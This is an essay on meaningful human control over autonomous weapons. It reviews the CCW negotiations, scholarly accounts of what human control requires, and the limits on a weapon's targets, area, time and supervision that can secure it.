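The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of scientists, gave a better reason for shifting the debate from defining autonomy to human control. In a 2019 statement, iPRAW compared two uses of the same autonomous function. A system that shoots down incoming munitions can remain under meaningful control through its design and continued supervision. If the system fires back at the source of the attack, someone must first understand the situation there and make a legal judgement. The two uses need different control although the autonomy is the same, so even with a perfect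 definition of autonomy, delegates would not have known what to require.

The deadlock over definitions is the best-supported explanation for the shift, because many delegations gave it themselves. The chair's summary for 2019 records their view that a "technology-neutral approach" would be more fruitful than discussing technical characteristics in detail.

But human control was no easier to define. The chair's 2018 list of terms had four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns, which delegates could combine into 192 phrases, such as "maintaining meaningful human control" and "exerting a minimum level of human participation." Delegates were still arguing about definitions, but the new argument was closer to what the law needed to regulate.

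Weapons already in service made it even harder to give a simple answer to whether human control should be required. In 2018 governments presented four examples, including a defence against rockets, artillery and mortars that relies on automation for speed while an operator watches. Another was an anti-tank artillery shell whose user selects only the target area. After release, nobody can call off its two munitions, which scan an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attack if they detect a target, and otherwise destroy themselves. The shell had been operational for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Its presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

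A rule requiring a person to approve every target would have outlawed this shell, so governments with similar weapons preferred to ask how much control was enough. Their choice of examples was not neutral, since the presentations stressed the benefits of autonomy. The existence of these weapons explains why "a machine may never select a target" was an unlikely basis for agreement, but not why the discussion changed when it did, because the weapons predate the talks.

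### Wording that opponents could share

The term "human control" was ambiguous enough to help keep negotiations going, because opponents could work on the same text before settling their disagreement. In 2014 UNIDIR called the idea "intuitively appealing" even without a precise definition. At a side event in April 2018, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch saw a basic consensus behind the rival terms "control", "judgment" and "intervention", according to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*.

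The consensus covered very different ideas. Statements to the expert group between 2017 and 2022 contain at least five pictures of what human control is:

- The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea mostly presented it as something that good technology can deliver. In the American formulation, weapons should "effectuate the intent of commanders and operators".
- Israel, Russia and India tended to treat it as a fact about all weapons. "Humans are always those who decide, and LAWS are decided upon," Israel argued in 2018.
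- France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland saw it mainly as a way to ensure compliance with the law.
- Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand emphasised that people must make the decisions to use force.
- The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of ten states from the Global South based it on morality and human dignity.

Israel and the Campaign could therefore both agree that humans must control weapons. Israel thought humans already did, so it saw no need for a new rule. The Campaign thought human control was at risk and wanted a treaty to protect it.

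But "meaningful human control" was too ambiguous for some states. Australia shared the American dislike of the word "control", which people could interpret in contradictory ways. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the American delegation insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 report, although earlier reports had used it. Brazil and Costa Rica criticised the decision. "Human–machine interaction" became the umbrella term instead. According to Kakko, Russia dismissed "meaningful human control" in 2021 as merely politicising the discussion.

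The wording that both sides could accept was much weaker than the campaigners' phrase, because switching on a weapon counts as a human–machine interaction even if the person has no idea what it will attack. The eleventh guiding principle prevents that from being enough only by requiring the interaction to ensure compliance with the law, which reopens the dispute about what the law demands.

Kakko nevertheless thinks the guiding principles explicitly include human control, citing the principle on interaction and another that mentions a "responsible chain of human command and control". This reads too much into them, because "command and control" is the ordinary military term for the system through which commanders direct their forces, and an army can have such a system without anyone controlling a particular attack.

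France and Germany used the list differently, presenting it as a political declaration. Article 36 (2019) criticised this and noted that the 2019 version added only one paragraph to the 2018 principles.

### Consensus, experts and campaigners

The consensus rule probably helps explain the timing. Delegates at the informal meetings before 2017 did not have to agree on conclusions, but the expert group had to agree on its reports. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on meaningful human control. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) reported that the session ran past one o'clock on Saturday morning and that the only recommendation delegates could agree on was to continue the existing mandate.

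Practical questions were easier to agree on because the answers did not commit anyone to a treaty. The 2019 chair's summary treats the type and degree of control as a matter to settle "regardless of the legal or political nature of any eventual instrument". This explanation is inferred from which proposals survived, since governments rarely state such motives. The consensus rule did not help every practical discussion, since it also allowed the United States to get "human control" taken out of the 2019 report.

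Another possible explanation is that the invited experts could say how to secure control but not whether to require it. Some of the 2018 presentations fit this explanation. Lydia Kostopoulos, a researcher at the Digital Society Institute in Berlin, gave delegates a matrix of human involvement at each stage of a weapon's life. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, described four difficulties in reviewing autonomous weapons, including when a change to a system requires a new review.

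Other experts disagreed on the more basic question. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur argued that an algorithm could assist a legal or ethical decision but not replace the judge who makes it. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian roboticist, asked whether it was better to let a human operator make a wrong decision and let people die, or to use smart weapons with far fewer casualties. Technical knowledge could not settle that dispute, and the way states organised the talks also pushed it aside. The panels' official subject was military applications, which favoured engineers. In 2019 Austria, Brazil and Mexico expressed concern about the lack of ethical considerations, but the following year's work plan covered legal, technological and military aspects, with ethics only to be borne in mind.

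Campaigners had their own reasons to talk about control. In 2014 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was best known for demanding a pre-emptive ban. After the April 2018 session, Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, told supporters of "significant convergence" on the urgent need for new international law to retain meaningful human control. This was too optimistic, since the United Nations report for that year also records the view that states needed no further legal measures. But the optimism made strategic sense. If almost every government endorsed human control, a treaty requiring it might be easier to win than a ban on a category that nobody could define.

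The campaigners kept calling for prohibition as they added demands for human control. By December 2021 Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty that would both preserve meaningful human control and ban autonomous weapons that target people. It urged states to negotiate elsewhere if the CCW would not act.

### Was "whether" ever settled?

By 2023 hardly any government openly defended weapons with no human control. But states still disagreed about whether control was a rule in its own right or only a means of obeying existing law. The guiding principles support the second view, because they require human–machine interaction to ensure compliance. In the 2018 discussions, delegates also based the need for control on the duty to comply with international humanitarian law.

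If control is only a means, the amount required depends on how well a weapon performs without it. The United States argued in 2018 that less human involvement might be more appropriate in some defensive systems, such as the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile, because a machine can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. This argument is reasonable, but if a machine complied with the law better than people did in every setting, the same reasoning could justify requiring almost no human control. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign proposed a separate obligation to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force", which would still bind the users of such a machine.

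Two governments could therefore accept the same limits on a weapon today but disagree about whether to keep them after the technology improves. Whether to require control had become part of the question of how much control to require.

States had also not decided whether some weapons are unacceptable however well people control them. Many governments came to favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but they disagreed about which to prohibit. In July 2022 a group of European states including France and Germany proposed outlawing weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". No government had said it wanted such weapons, and the ban would not apply to any weapon under adequate control.

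Among other prohibitions, the ICRC and the campaigners proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such a weapon would be illegal even if its user confined it to a small area for ten minutes and watched it throughout. Delegates had discussed the distinction between people and objects in 2019, when Ireland was among those that considered it irrelevant. Some noted that an autonomous system used against equipment might later be used against people. None of the expert group's agreed texts up to 2023 prohibited autonomous weapons from targeting people. The new mandate allowed states to propose such a ban as one of the "elements", but under the consensus rule any government could keep it out.

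## What must a human know and do for control to count?

Delegates in Geneva could discuss the "type and degree" of human control without saying when a particular person had it. Philosophers, lawyers and military researchers have proposed ways to decide this, and they disagree most about weapons that keep operating once no one can intervene.

Suppose an army wants to destroy the truck-mounted radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. Its intelligence staff believe several are moving around a farming district with a small town at one edge. An officer launches a loitering munition whose target profile is the radio emission of that type of radar. An operator watches through the munition's camera and can call off an attack until jamming cuts the link. The munition keeps searching. Later, a radar truck parks beside a clinic in the town, its crew switch on the transmitter, and the munition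 dives at the truck. The scenario is realistic, since Israel's Harpy NG can search an area for radars for up to nine hours with no further human input.

Control looks doubtful under Roff and Moyes's four elements, since the operator had neither current information nor a way to intervene. But the elements leave open how far a careful decision before launch could have made up for that.

### Tracking and tracing

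Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start with the older question of when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. They draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person has "guidance control" over an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot step into the street to help a stranger fails the first condition, because he recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because the reasons he may respond to are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this account to weapons by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act.

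Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The weapon must be one that would have behaved differently if the facts had been different, so getting one attack right is not enough. For example, it must detect children if they are at the target, and not report any if there are none. They illustrate the danger with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

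The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Tracing can fail without any malice if no one person meets both requirements. For example, the programmers may know the system's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

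Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon during an attack, so the broken link does not by itself show that control was missing in the radar case. The munition fails the tracking condition because it measures only radio emissions. The officer has reason to destroy a radar truck in a field and strong reason not to destroy one beside a clinic, but the munition behaves the same way in both places. The link still matters because the officer's reasons can change after launch. If the two armies agreed a ceasefire during the flight, nobody could pass that on to the weapon.

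The strike would satisfy tracing if the officer knew that the munition could not recognise a clinic and that jamming might cut off the operator, and accepted the blame in advance. It would fail tracing if the officer had picked up the idea in training that the software avoided buildings.

Oddly, this implies that a commander who knows a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway for military gain, has meaningful control. The weapon serves the commander's reasons, and a court would know whom to convict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this implication because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. But it means that tracking protects civilians only if someone has already decided whose reasons are relevant. They leave that question open, and allow that designers' or legislators' reasons might count instead of the operator's.

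Tracking is also hard to verify, although the definition requires a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Testers can drive radar trucks around a range in many combinations of weather, terrain and nearby buildings, but an enemy will find combinations they did not test. A munition with a fixed emission profile is fairly easy to verify, because engineers can list most of what would set it off. A weapon that has learned to recognise vehicles from images might be relying on an incidental feature, like the snow, and a good test record would not rule that out. The paper concedes that evaluators may need to set a "reasonable threshold" of reliability, but it does not propose one.

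### Five levels of control

A treaty inspector would find it easier to check what the operator does than what the operator knows. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) begins with three purposes of human control, derived from the arguments about law, accountability and dignity. As a fail-safe, a human prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As the bearer of responsibility, a human ensures that a court can hold someone liable for a crime. As a moral agent, a human makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

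To say how much involvement these roles require, they adapt a scale devised by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- Level 1: a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- Level 2: a program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
- Level 3: a program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
- Level 4: a program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
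- Level 5: a program selects and attacks targets on the basis of the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for all weapons. States could agree exceptions as "if-then" rules that set the level of control according to what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. If a weapon only defends against incoming rockets and shells, as Israel's Iron Dome does, level 4 might be enough. If planners have already chosen the target, level 3 is enough, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 would also be the minimum for a robot sentry that targets people where there are no civilians, so that someone can check whether an intruder is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so weapons with these features would need control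 closer to levels 1 and 2.

The radar-hunting munition operated at level 4 until the jamming and at level 5 afterwards. Under this scheme, neither level is acceptable and an operator should have chosen each truck, because the munition is an offensive weapon that loiters and finds its targets in flight, and the trucks have crews inside.

The two scholars later said explicitly that level 5 was incompatible with meaningful control, unless the limits on space and time were so tight that each targeting decision still clearly belonged to a person. A salvo fired at one particular line of tanks would meet that condition, even if the missiles divided the tanks among themselves, but a missile that searches a box drawn on a map would not. Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile lends this some support. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version because the original could only search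 for its own targets, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The new version let a person select the target with a laser.

The scheme fits fast defensive weapons badly. It classes a ship's close-in gun as level 4, but the gun operates at level 5 when a missile leaves the crew no time to use their stop button. States would have to either outlaw a weapon that few people object to or accept a supervisor who cannot act as a fail-safe. The five levels also omit the main reasons the gun is acceptable, which are that little else at sea resembles an incoming missile and that the crew decide when to switch the gun on.

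They also describe what the operator does but not how well the operator does it. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add requirements for training, to stop operators trusting the machine blindly, and for displays that let operators understand what it is doing and why. They admit that current machine-learning systems make such explanations difficult. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, rejects accounts of control that implicitly rule out all fully autonomous use. Wood argues that some systems extend the user's will, and that people can use these with control and remain responsible for them.

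### Control before launch

In a modern air force, much of the thinking about a strike happens before anyone releases a weapon. Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, describes a typical mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives Ekelhof's views, not the organisation's. An F-16 pilot sets out at night in heavy rain to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Staff officers have already approved the target, estimated the danger to civilians and recommended the bombs. The pilot flies within range and presses a switch at the computer's prompt. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

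This pilot looks uncomfortably like the person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, yet the mission is routine. Ekelhof concludes that the right question may be whether the military organisation controls its critical decisions about targets, not whether the pilot controls the weapon.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, follows those decisions through the six phases of NATO's targeting process:

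1. The commander turns political guidance, including the broad sets of targets that NATO's governing council has approved, into military objectives.
2. Staff analyse possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and draw up a prioritised list for the commander's approval.
3. Specialists match a weapon or other means to each target and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
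5. The units plan and carry out the attacks.
6. Analysts assess the results, which may lead the commander to change the objectives.

Discussions of autonomous weapons focus on the fifth phase. The Lieber Institute notes, for example, that the ICRC wants human control over a weapon's "critical functions". Ekelhof replies that target selection, supposedly one of those functions, mostly happens in the second phase, when the staff may not yet have considered any weapon. Intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. New software could therefore strengthen human control by giving these personnel a better picture of the battlefield, or weaken it long before a weapon is in the air.

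Drawing on the same NATO doctrine, Mark Roorda argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that in many situations armed forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input. They would have to follow steps like NATO's, and humans would still have to decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time.

The staff could complete only part of this process for the strike on the radar truck. They could confirm that the emissions came from an enemy radar and that destroying such radars served the campaign. But they could not estimate the collateral damage, because nobody knew where the munition would hit. It flies to wherever a truck transmits, rather than to coordinates that someone has checked, as the F-16's bomb does. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which counts decisions at the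 planning stage as human control. Planning works for targets that staff can map in advance, but the conditions that justified launching a loitering weapon may change while it circles.

Ekelhof's approach can accommodate this, since it allows for the pilot to have a very different role in ensuring that a strike is legal when the target is unexpected. Applied carefully, it does not excuse the strike at the clinic, because there was no estimate of harm for the place where the munition struck.

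### Designers, planners and the problem of many hands

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, also considers the people who build the weapon. She imagines a drone that asks its operator to authorise a strike on a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. With one second left, the drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, and kills six noncombatants. Public debate would centre on the operator, but Trabucco also asks about the planner who authorised autonomous strikes in that environment and the developers who set the limits of the drone's behaviour. Developers also affect the operator's choice, because an operator may respond differently to a screen that shows a 95 per cent probability of an enemy than to one that shows a 5 per cent probability of a mistake.

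In the radar case, a developer may have made the most important decision years earlier, by programming the munition to keep searching after it lost contact rather than return or destroy itself. Elands (2023) proposes that developers, operators and those who oversee them repeatedly evaluate and adjust such systems throughout the systems' life cycle. A report on the clinic could then lead them to change the setting before the next launch.

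The legal scholar Tim McFarland goes furthest, arguing in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog that running an autonomous weapon's software is itself a form of human control, because humans write the software that determines how the weapon behaves. On this view, the choice is between a person making a decision during the attack and a person defining the decision process earlier. This usefully corrects talk of machines "deciding" to kill. But by the same reasoning a landmine is under human control, since it does what its designer intended, so the argument doesn't establish that the control is good enough. One reader objected that programmers could not anticipate what a learning system would learn. McFarland replied that developers would have to constrain the learning and verify the result, but conceded that nobody had settled whether they must foresee every change or only keep the behaviour within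 acceptable limits.

The more people share control, the more easily each can assume that someone else has dealt with a problem. The munition's developers might assume that armies would keep it away from towns. The planner might rely on the operator to call off bad strikes, and the intelligence staff might check the type of radar but not the places where a radar could park. The officer who launches the munition trusts all of them. Everyone has exercised some control, but nobody has considered whether a strike beside the clinic would be acceptable. Trabucco avoids claiming that the stages add up to meaningful control. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* warns against treating the spread of agency across people and systems as a straightforward problem.

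Tracing offers a partial remedy, because it requires one person to understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are not satisfied with Roorda's reliance on procedure. A procedure can make a commander responsible without giving the commander the necessary understanding. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes:

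- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with those of human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area;
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular setting;
- whether the mission may need closer human supervision;
- whether the staff could deactivate it immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over;
- how well trained its operators are.

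Few generals could assess all of this alone, so an army that wants to rely on distributed control has to combine many specialists' knowledge into a form one person can understand and act on.

### Control over effects

The ICRC reads existing law as requiring users to foresee and limit what a weapon does, but not to steer it continuously. On this reading, control therefore depends less on who contributed to a strike than on the user's judgement, when activating the weapon, that every possible strike would be lawful. McFarland takes a similar view, defining meaningful control as "whatever measures are necessary, whether human or technical" to keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law.

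To make that judgement, the user needs to understand the weapon and its surroundings. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, users with this understanding can choose the right weapon and limit the context in which it operates. Doing both makes the weapon's effects predictable. Users can lack this understanding because they do not know the system, trust it too much, or know too little about where it is operating.

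The officer in the radar case needed to know what else emits a similar signal, where civilians live, how long the munition can stay in the air, what its warhead would do to a neighbouring building and what happens if the link fails. From these facts, the officer could have foreseen that a truck might park in the town when nobody could stop the strike. The officer should have confined the munition to the farmland or not launched it. This would be true even if the munition had happened to hit a truck in an empty field, because the judgement depends on what the officer could foresee at launch.

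On this reading of the law, the officer should have planned for the possibility of losing contact, so losing it is not a separate failure. The new rules the ICRC has proposed to states since 2021 are stricter because they also call for human supervision and the ability to intervene.

A forecast made at launch becomes less reliable with every hour of flight, because families may flee along new roads and a radar crew may park beside a clinic for protection. It is also unclear how certain an officer must be. Nobody can rule out that a civilian car will pass a radar truck, so in practice the standard must depend on what is reasonably foreseeable, and honest officers will disagree about that. People who accept the argument from dignity will also find the test incomplete, because it does not require anyone to decide whether to attack the particular crew inside the truck.

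### Where the verdicts differ

None of these accounts supports the claim that anyone adequately controlled the strike at the clinic, but they disagree about variations of the case. In one, the officer sends the munition over uninhabited desert for a short time, and the link still fails. In another, the munition searches the original district and the link holds, but the operator picks each truck from a blurred image in which a clinic looks like any other building.

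| Account | Desert, link lost | Town, operator picks the truck from a blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | Control, if someone understood the munition and accepted responsibility | No control: the munition would strike whether or not the building was a clinic |
| Five levels | No control, unless states had agreed an exception | Meets level 2, but may fail the added requirements on displays and training |
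| Distributed and life-cycle control | Probably control, if staff checked the area and the lost-link setting | Doubtful: a person was added, but still no estimate of harm |
| Control over effects | Control, if every possible strike was foreseeably lawful | No control: the user could not foresee or limit the harm |

The accounts differ on the desert case because the five levels depend mainly on a human act at the time of the attack, while the others allow earlier knowledge to replace it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly accept this substitution, arguing that a driverless car that cannot cope safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if cyclists have separate lanes. An empty desert compensates in the same way for a munition that cannot recognise civilians. In the town, the operator performs the required act but lacks the knowledge that would make it useful. How often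 real operators are in that position is a question for experiments.

Control over effects is the most useful of these tests for an officer deciding whether to launch, because it depends on facts the officer can ask about and limits the officer can set. It works best when combined with tracing, so that one identifiable person has to know those facts. The five levels take less account of circumstances, but they are harder to interpret loosely. A government could call almost any district predictable enough, but it would have more trouble claiming that an operator chose a truck as a target after the link had failed.

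The developers could also have programmed the munition to abandon its search when it lost contact. That would have spared the clinic, but it would also have let the enemy protect every radar in the district with a jammer.

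## Which limits on weapons and their use can secure control?

Programming a munition to give up its search when it loses contact is one of many limits that developers and commanders can place on an autonomous weapon. Most of these limits have a military cost, and each leaves some kinds of error untouched. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sort them into three groups:

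- limits on the weapon, such as what it may attack, where, for how long and with what effect;
- limits on the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area;
- limits through human–machine interaction, such as supervision and the ability to step in.

SIPRI and the ICRC ran the study jointly, bringing experts to Stockholm in June 2019 to discuss fictional but realistic weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The limits should reduce or compensate for the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike. Boulanin and colleagues want users to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where they use it, and to exercise judgement and intent in each attack. They found no single combination of limits that would achieve this everywhere, but concluded that decisions made during design or planning cannot replace limits set for the particular attack.

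### What the weapon may attack

A weapon that reacts only to the heat and shape of a tank is unlikely to attack a family car, and the narrower its target profile, the fewer civilian objects will match. But no profile can show what people are using an object for, so Boulanin and colleagues consider profiles that also fit civilian vehicles particularly worrying unless the user can reliably keep all such vehicles out of the area. Developers can also program a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, but this protects only the buildings somebody has mapped and would leave out a clinic that opened last week.

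In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues treated the type of target as one variable among many. They thought that weapons aimed at people would probably need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes stricter limits. It renews the ICRC's call to ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It would also allow other autonomous weapons to target only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts in the Geneva talks included this second restriction, but it had disappeared by the summer of 2026.

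The ICRC doubts that weapons aimed at people could spare soldiers who surrender. It also fears that police would use these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. The restriction to objects that are military by nature deals with objects whose status changes. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

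Fixed rules are easier to check than a case-by-case balance, because an inspector can ask what a target profile represents without knowing the tactical situation. But limiting targets to military objectives by nature and banning the targeting of people would leave gaps. A military radar parked beside a clinic is a military objective by nature, so only the general rules on proportionality and precautions would protect the clinic. The ban on targeting people would not protect the radar's crew, because the weapon reacts to the radar. Armies would also lose some uses that may be lawful today, such as sending an autonomous weapon against a bridge while enemy columns are crossing it.

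### Area, time and the number of attacks

A commander can fix a weapon in place, confine it to a defined area or switch it on for only a short time. These limits reduce the number of civilian objects the weapon will encounter. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the size of the reduction.

Suppose a munition searches for military trucks, and its sensor sometimes mistakes a civilian truck for one. The expected number of wrongful attacks, meaning the average over many such missions, is:

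q × A × (d + m × T)

Here q is the chance that the munition mistakes a civilian truck for a target and attacks it. A is the search area in square kilometres, and T is the search time in hours. The area starts with d civilian trucks per square kilometre, and another m arrive per square kilometre each hour. Let q be 0.02, d be 0.5 and m be 0.075.

Over 40 square kilometres and two hours, the munition encounters 20 civilian trucks that were there at the start and 6 that arrive later. It attacks 2 per cent of them, so the expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is 0.52. If the commander cuts the search to 5 square kilometres and half an hour, the munition encounters fewer than three civilian trucks and the expected number falls to about 0.05.

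Most of that improvement comes from the smaller area. Searching the full 40 square kilometres for only half an hour would still give 0.43 expected wrongful attacks, because most of the trucks were there when the search began. Near a busy road, time would matter much more. If two trucks arrived per square kilometre each hour, a two-hour search of the larger area would produce 3.6 expected wrongful attacks, and a half-hour search 1.2. A commander therefore needs to know something about the traffic to decide which limit to tighten.

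The result also depends on q, which the commander may have little reason to trust. Perhaps the testers never saw trucks with the canvas covers common in this district, and the true value here is 0.5. The expected number of wrongful attacks over the larger area and two hours would then be 13. If a cap on engagements makes the munition stop after two attacks, it cannot make more than two wrongful ones, whatever the value of q. With the original value of q, the cap would hardly change the average, since few missions would involve more than two mistakes. The cap protects against a badly wrong estimate, and so against the kind of fault that worried Horowitz and Scharre, in which one weapon attacks many wrong targets.

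The cap has to apply to the whole group of weapons, because launching thirty munitions with one warhead each can result in thirty mistaken strikes if they share faulty software.

The model counts only mistaken targets, so a correct hit on a military truck that also destroys the clinic next door adds nothing to the total. It counts a truck with one driver the same as a truck carrying twenty people. It assumes that the munition examines each truck once, but a real one may circle back and have another chance to make a mistake, which would make a short search more valuable than it is in the model. It also leaves out the possibility that an enemy might disguise military trucks as civilian ones or use decoys to draw attacks into a town. No rule of international humanitarian law makes 0.05 acceptable or 0.52 unlawful, so the attacker still has to judge the particular attack.

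### Keeping the mission fixed and stopping the weapon

Limits on targets, area and time are useful only if the weapon cannot change them. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* lists preventing changes "without meaningful human control" as a core element of effective rules. If a munition sent to attack radars in one valley finds none, it should not add trucks to its targets or move to the next valley.

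A rule that bars changes only to a weapon's formal orders would not be enough if its software keeps learning during the flight. The mission may still be "attack tanks" while the range of objects that the weapon treats as tanks shifts. The rule therefore has to bar changes to the target profile too. This gives up some military value, since a weapon that could adapt to new camouflage in flight would be harder to fool.

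Being able to stop a weapon guards against errors that nobody foresaw. The operator may send a command, or the weapon may automatically stop, destroy itself or return to a set place when it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. An operator's command needs a working link and enough time. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a delay of minutes makes the command useless in the last seconds of a dive. An automatic stop needs no link, but the weapon must detect that something is wrong. If an enemy feeds it false position signals, its software may calculate that it is still inside its permitted area when it is over a town, where self-destruction would also be dangerous.

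### Controlling the surroundings

Armed forces can also make the area where a weapon is used safer instead of changing the weapon. At sea and in the air, they can declare and enforce zones closed to civilian ships and aircraft. On land, they can put up fences and warning signs or broadcast warnings. They already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences. In an area empty of civilians, even a weapon with crude sensors may be acceptable.

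These measures suit defenders much better than attackers. A garrison can fence the ground around its own base, but an army that sends munitions behind enemy lines usually cannot close the roads there. Warnings may not reach people, or may reach people who have nowhere else to go. Boulanin and colleagues stress that a user who takes these measures must still apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, so a civilian who walks past a warning sign keeps full legal protection.

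When one group of limits is weak, the others need to be stricter. If a user cannot control or even observe the area, the weapon needs a narrower target profile, a shorter search or closer supervision. If the enemy is likely to jam the link to the weapon, the user cannot count on supervision either. Over contested territory with civilians nearby, the only limits left may be those built into the weapon. The ICRC (2026) has warned that constraints on where autonomous weapons operate and what they attack are being loosened, which would weaken the limits that matter most in that situation.

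### Supervision, displays and training

Supervision can catch errors that the designers did not expect, if someone is watching the right thing. The engineers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues use, concluded that one operator cannot follow the targets, the surroundings and the machine's condition at once. They proposed using one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need twenty-one. An army that buys autonomous drones to save personnel will be tempted to use fewer people. Supervision is poorly suited to weapons that must react faster than people can, however many people are watching, so Boulanin and colleagues want stricter limits on those weapons and their surroundings.

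The display determines what a supervisor can notice. Research on robots suggests that a display should help operators understand the wider situation, show how accurate the information is likely to be, and free them from steering so that they can concentrate on their main task. But a display cannot show what the sensors don't measure. An operator who sees radar contacts as symbols cannot tell that one of them is parked outside a school.

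Training should teach operators what the weapon cannot do as well as what it can. John Hawley, another researcher cited by Boulanin and colleagues, adds that operators need to learn from experience when to trust the machine and when to look more closely, and to practise rare and confusing cases. Without proper training, in his words, the operator is "a warm body at the system's control station". Skills also fade without practice, so a single course before deployment is not enough.

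Article 36 complained that the CCW draft of November 2024 did not clearly require users to understand the weapon and its likely effects where they use it. The omission is serious because an officer needs that understanding to choose a sensible area, duration or cap. Even good training cannot provide it if the developers cannot predict what the weapon will do.

### What testing can establish

Testing supplies the evidence for the other measures and for any estimate of q. In its 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to keep several provisions already in the expert group's draft. These require testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and adequately predictable and reliable functions, set out four specific measures for exercising human judgement and control, and ban the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The working paper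 and the 2020 study agree that users must be able to foresee and limit effects. They differ mainly over targets, where the ICRC now wants two absolute rules that supervision or careful planning could not replace.

Even a long run of successful tests can establish only a limited amount about a weapon's reliability. To be 95 per cent confident that the munition in the worked example misidentifies no more than 2 per cent of civilian trucks, testers would need about 150 encounters without a mistake, and those encounters would have to resemble real ones. After a software update, testers strictly have to start again unless they can show that the change does not affect how the weapon recognises targets.

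### How the United States and Britain apply limits

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 contains most of these measures but sets no maximum area, duration or number of engagements. It requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they cannot, they must break off or get further input from the operator. This rule would allow a munition to search a whole province for a week if the commander intended it to.

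The directive relies on approvals to keep such intentions reasonable. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. Senior officials review each of these weapons again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", that testing has included possible enemy countermeasures, and that trained operators can readily understand the controls. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule works better for changes that engineers make between missions than for changes that software makes during a mission.

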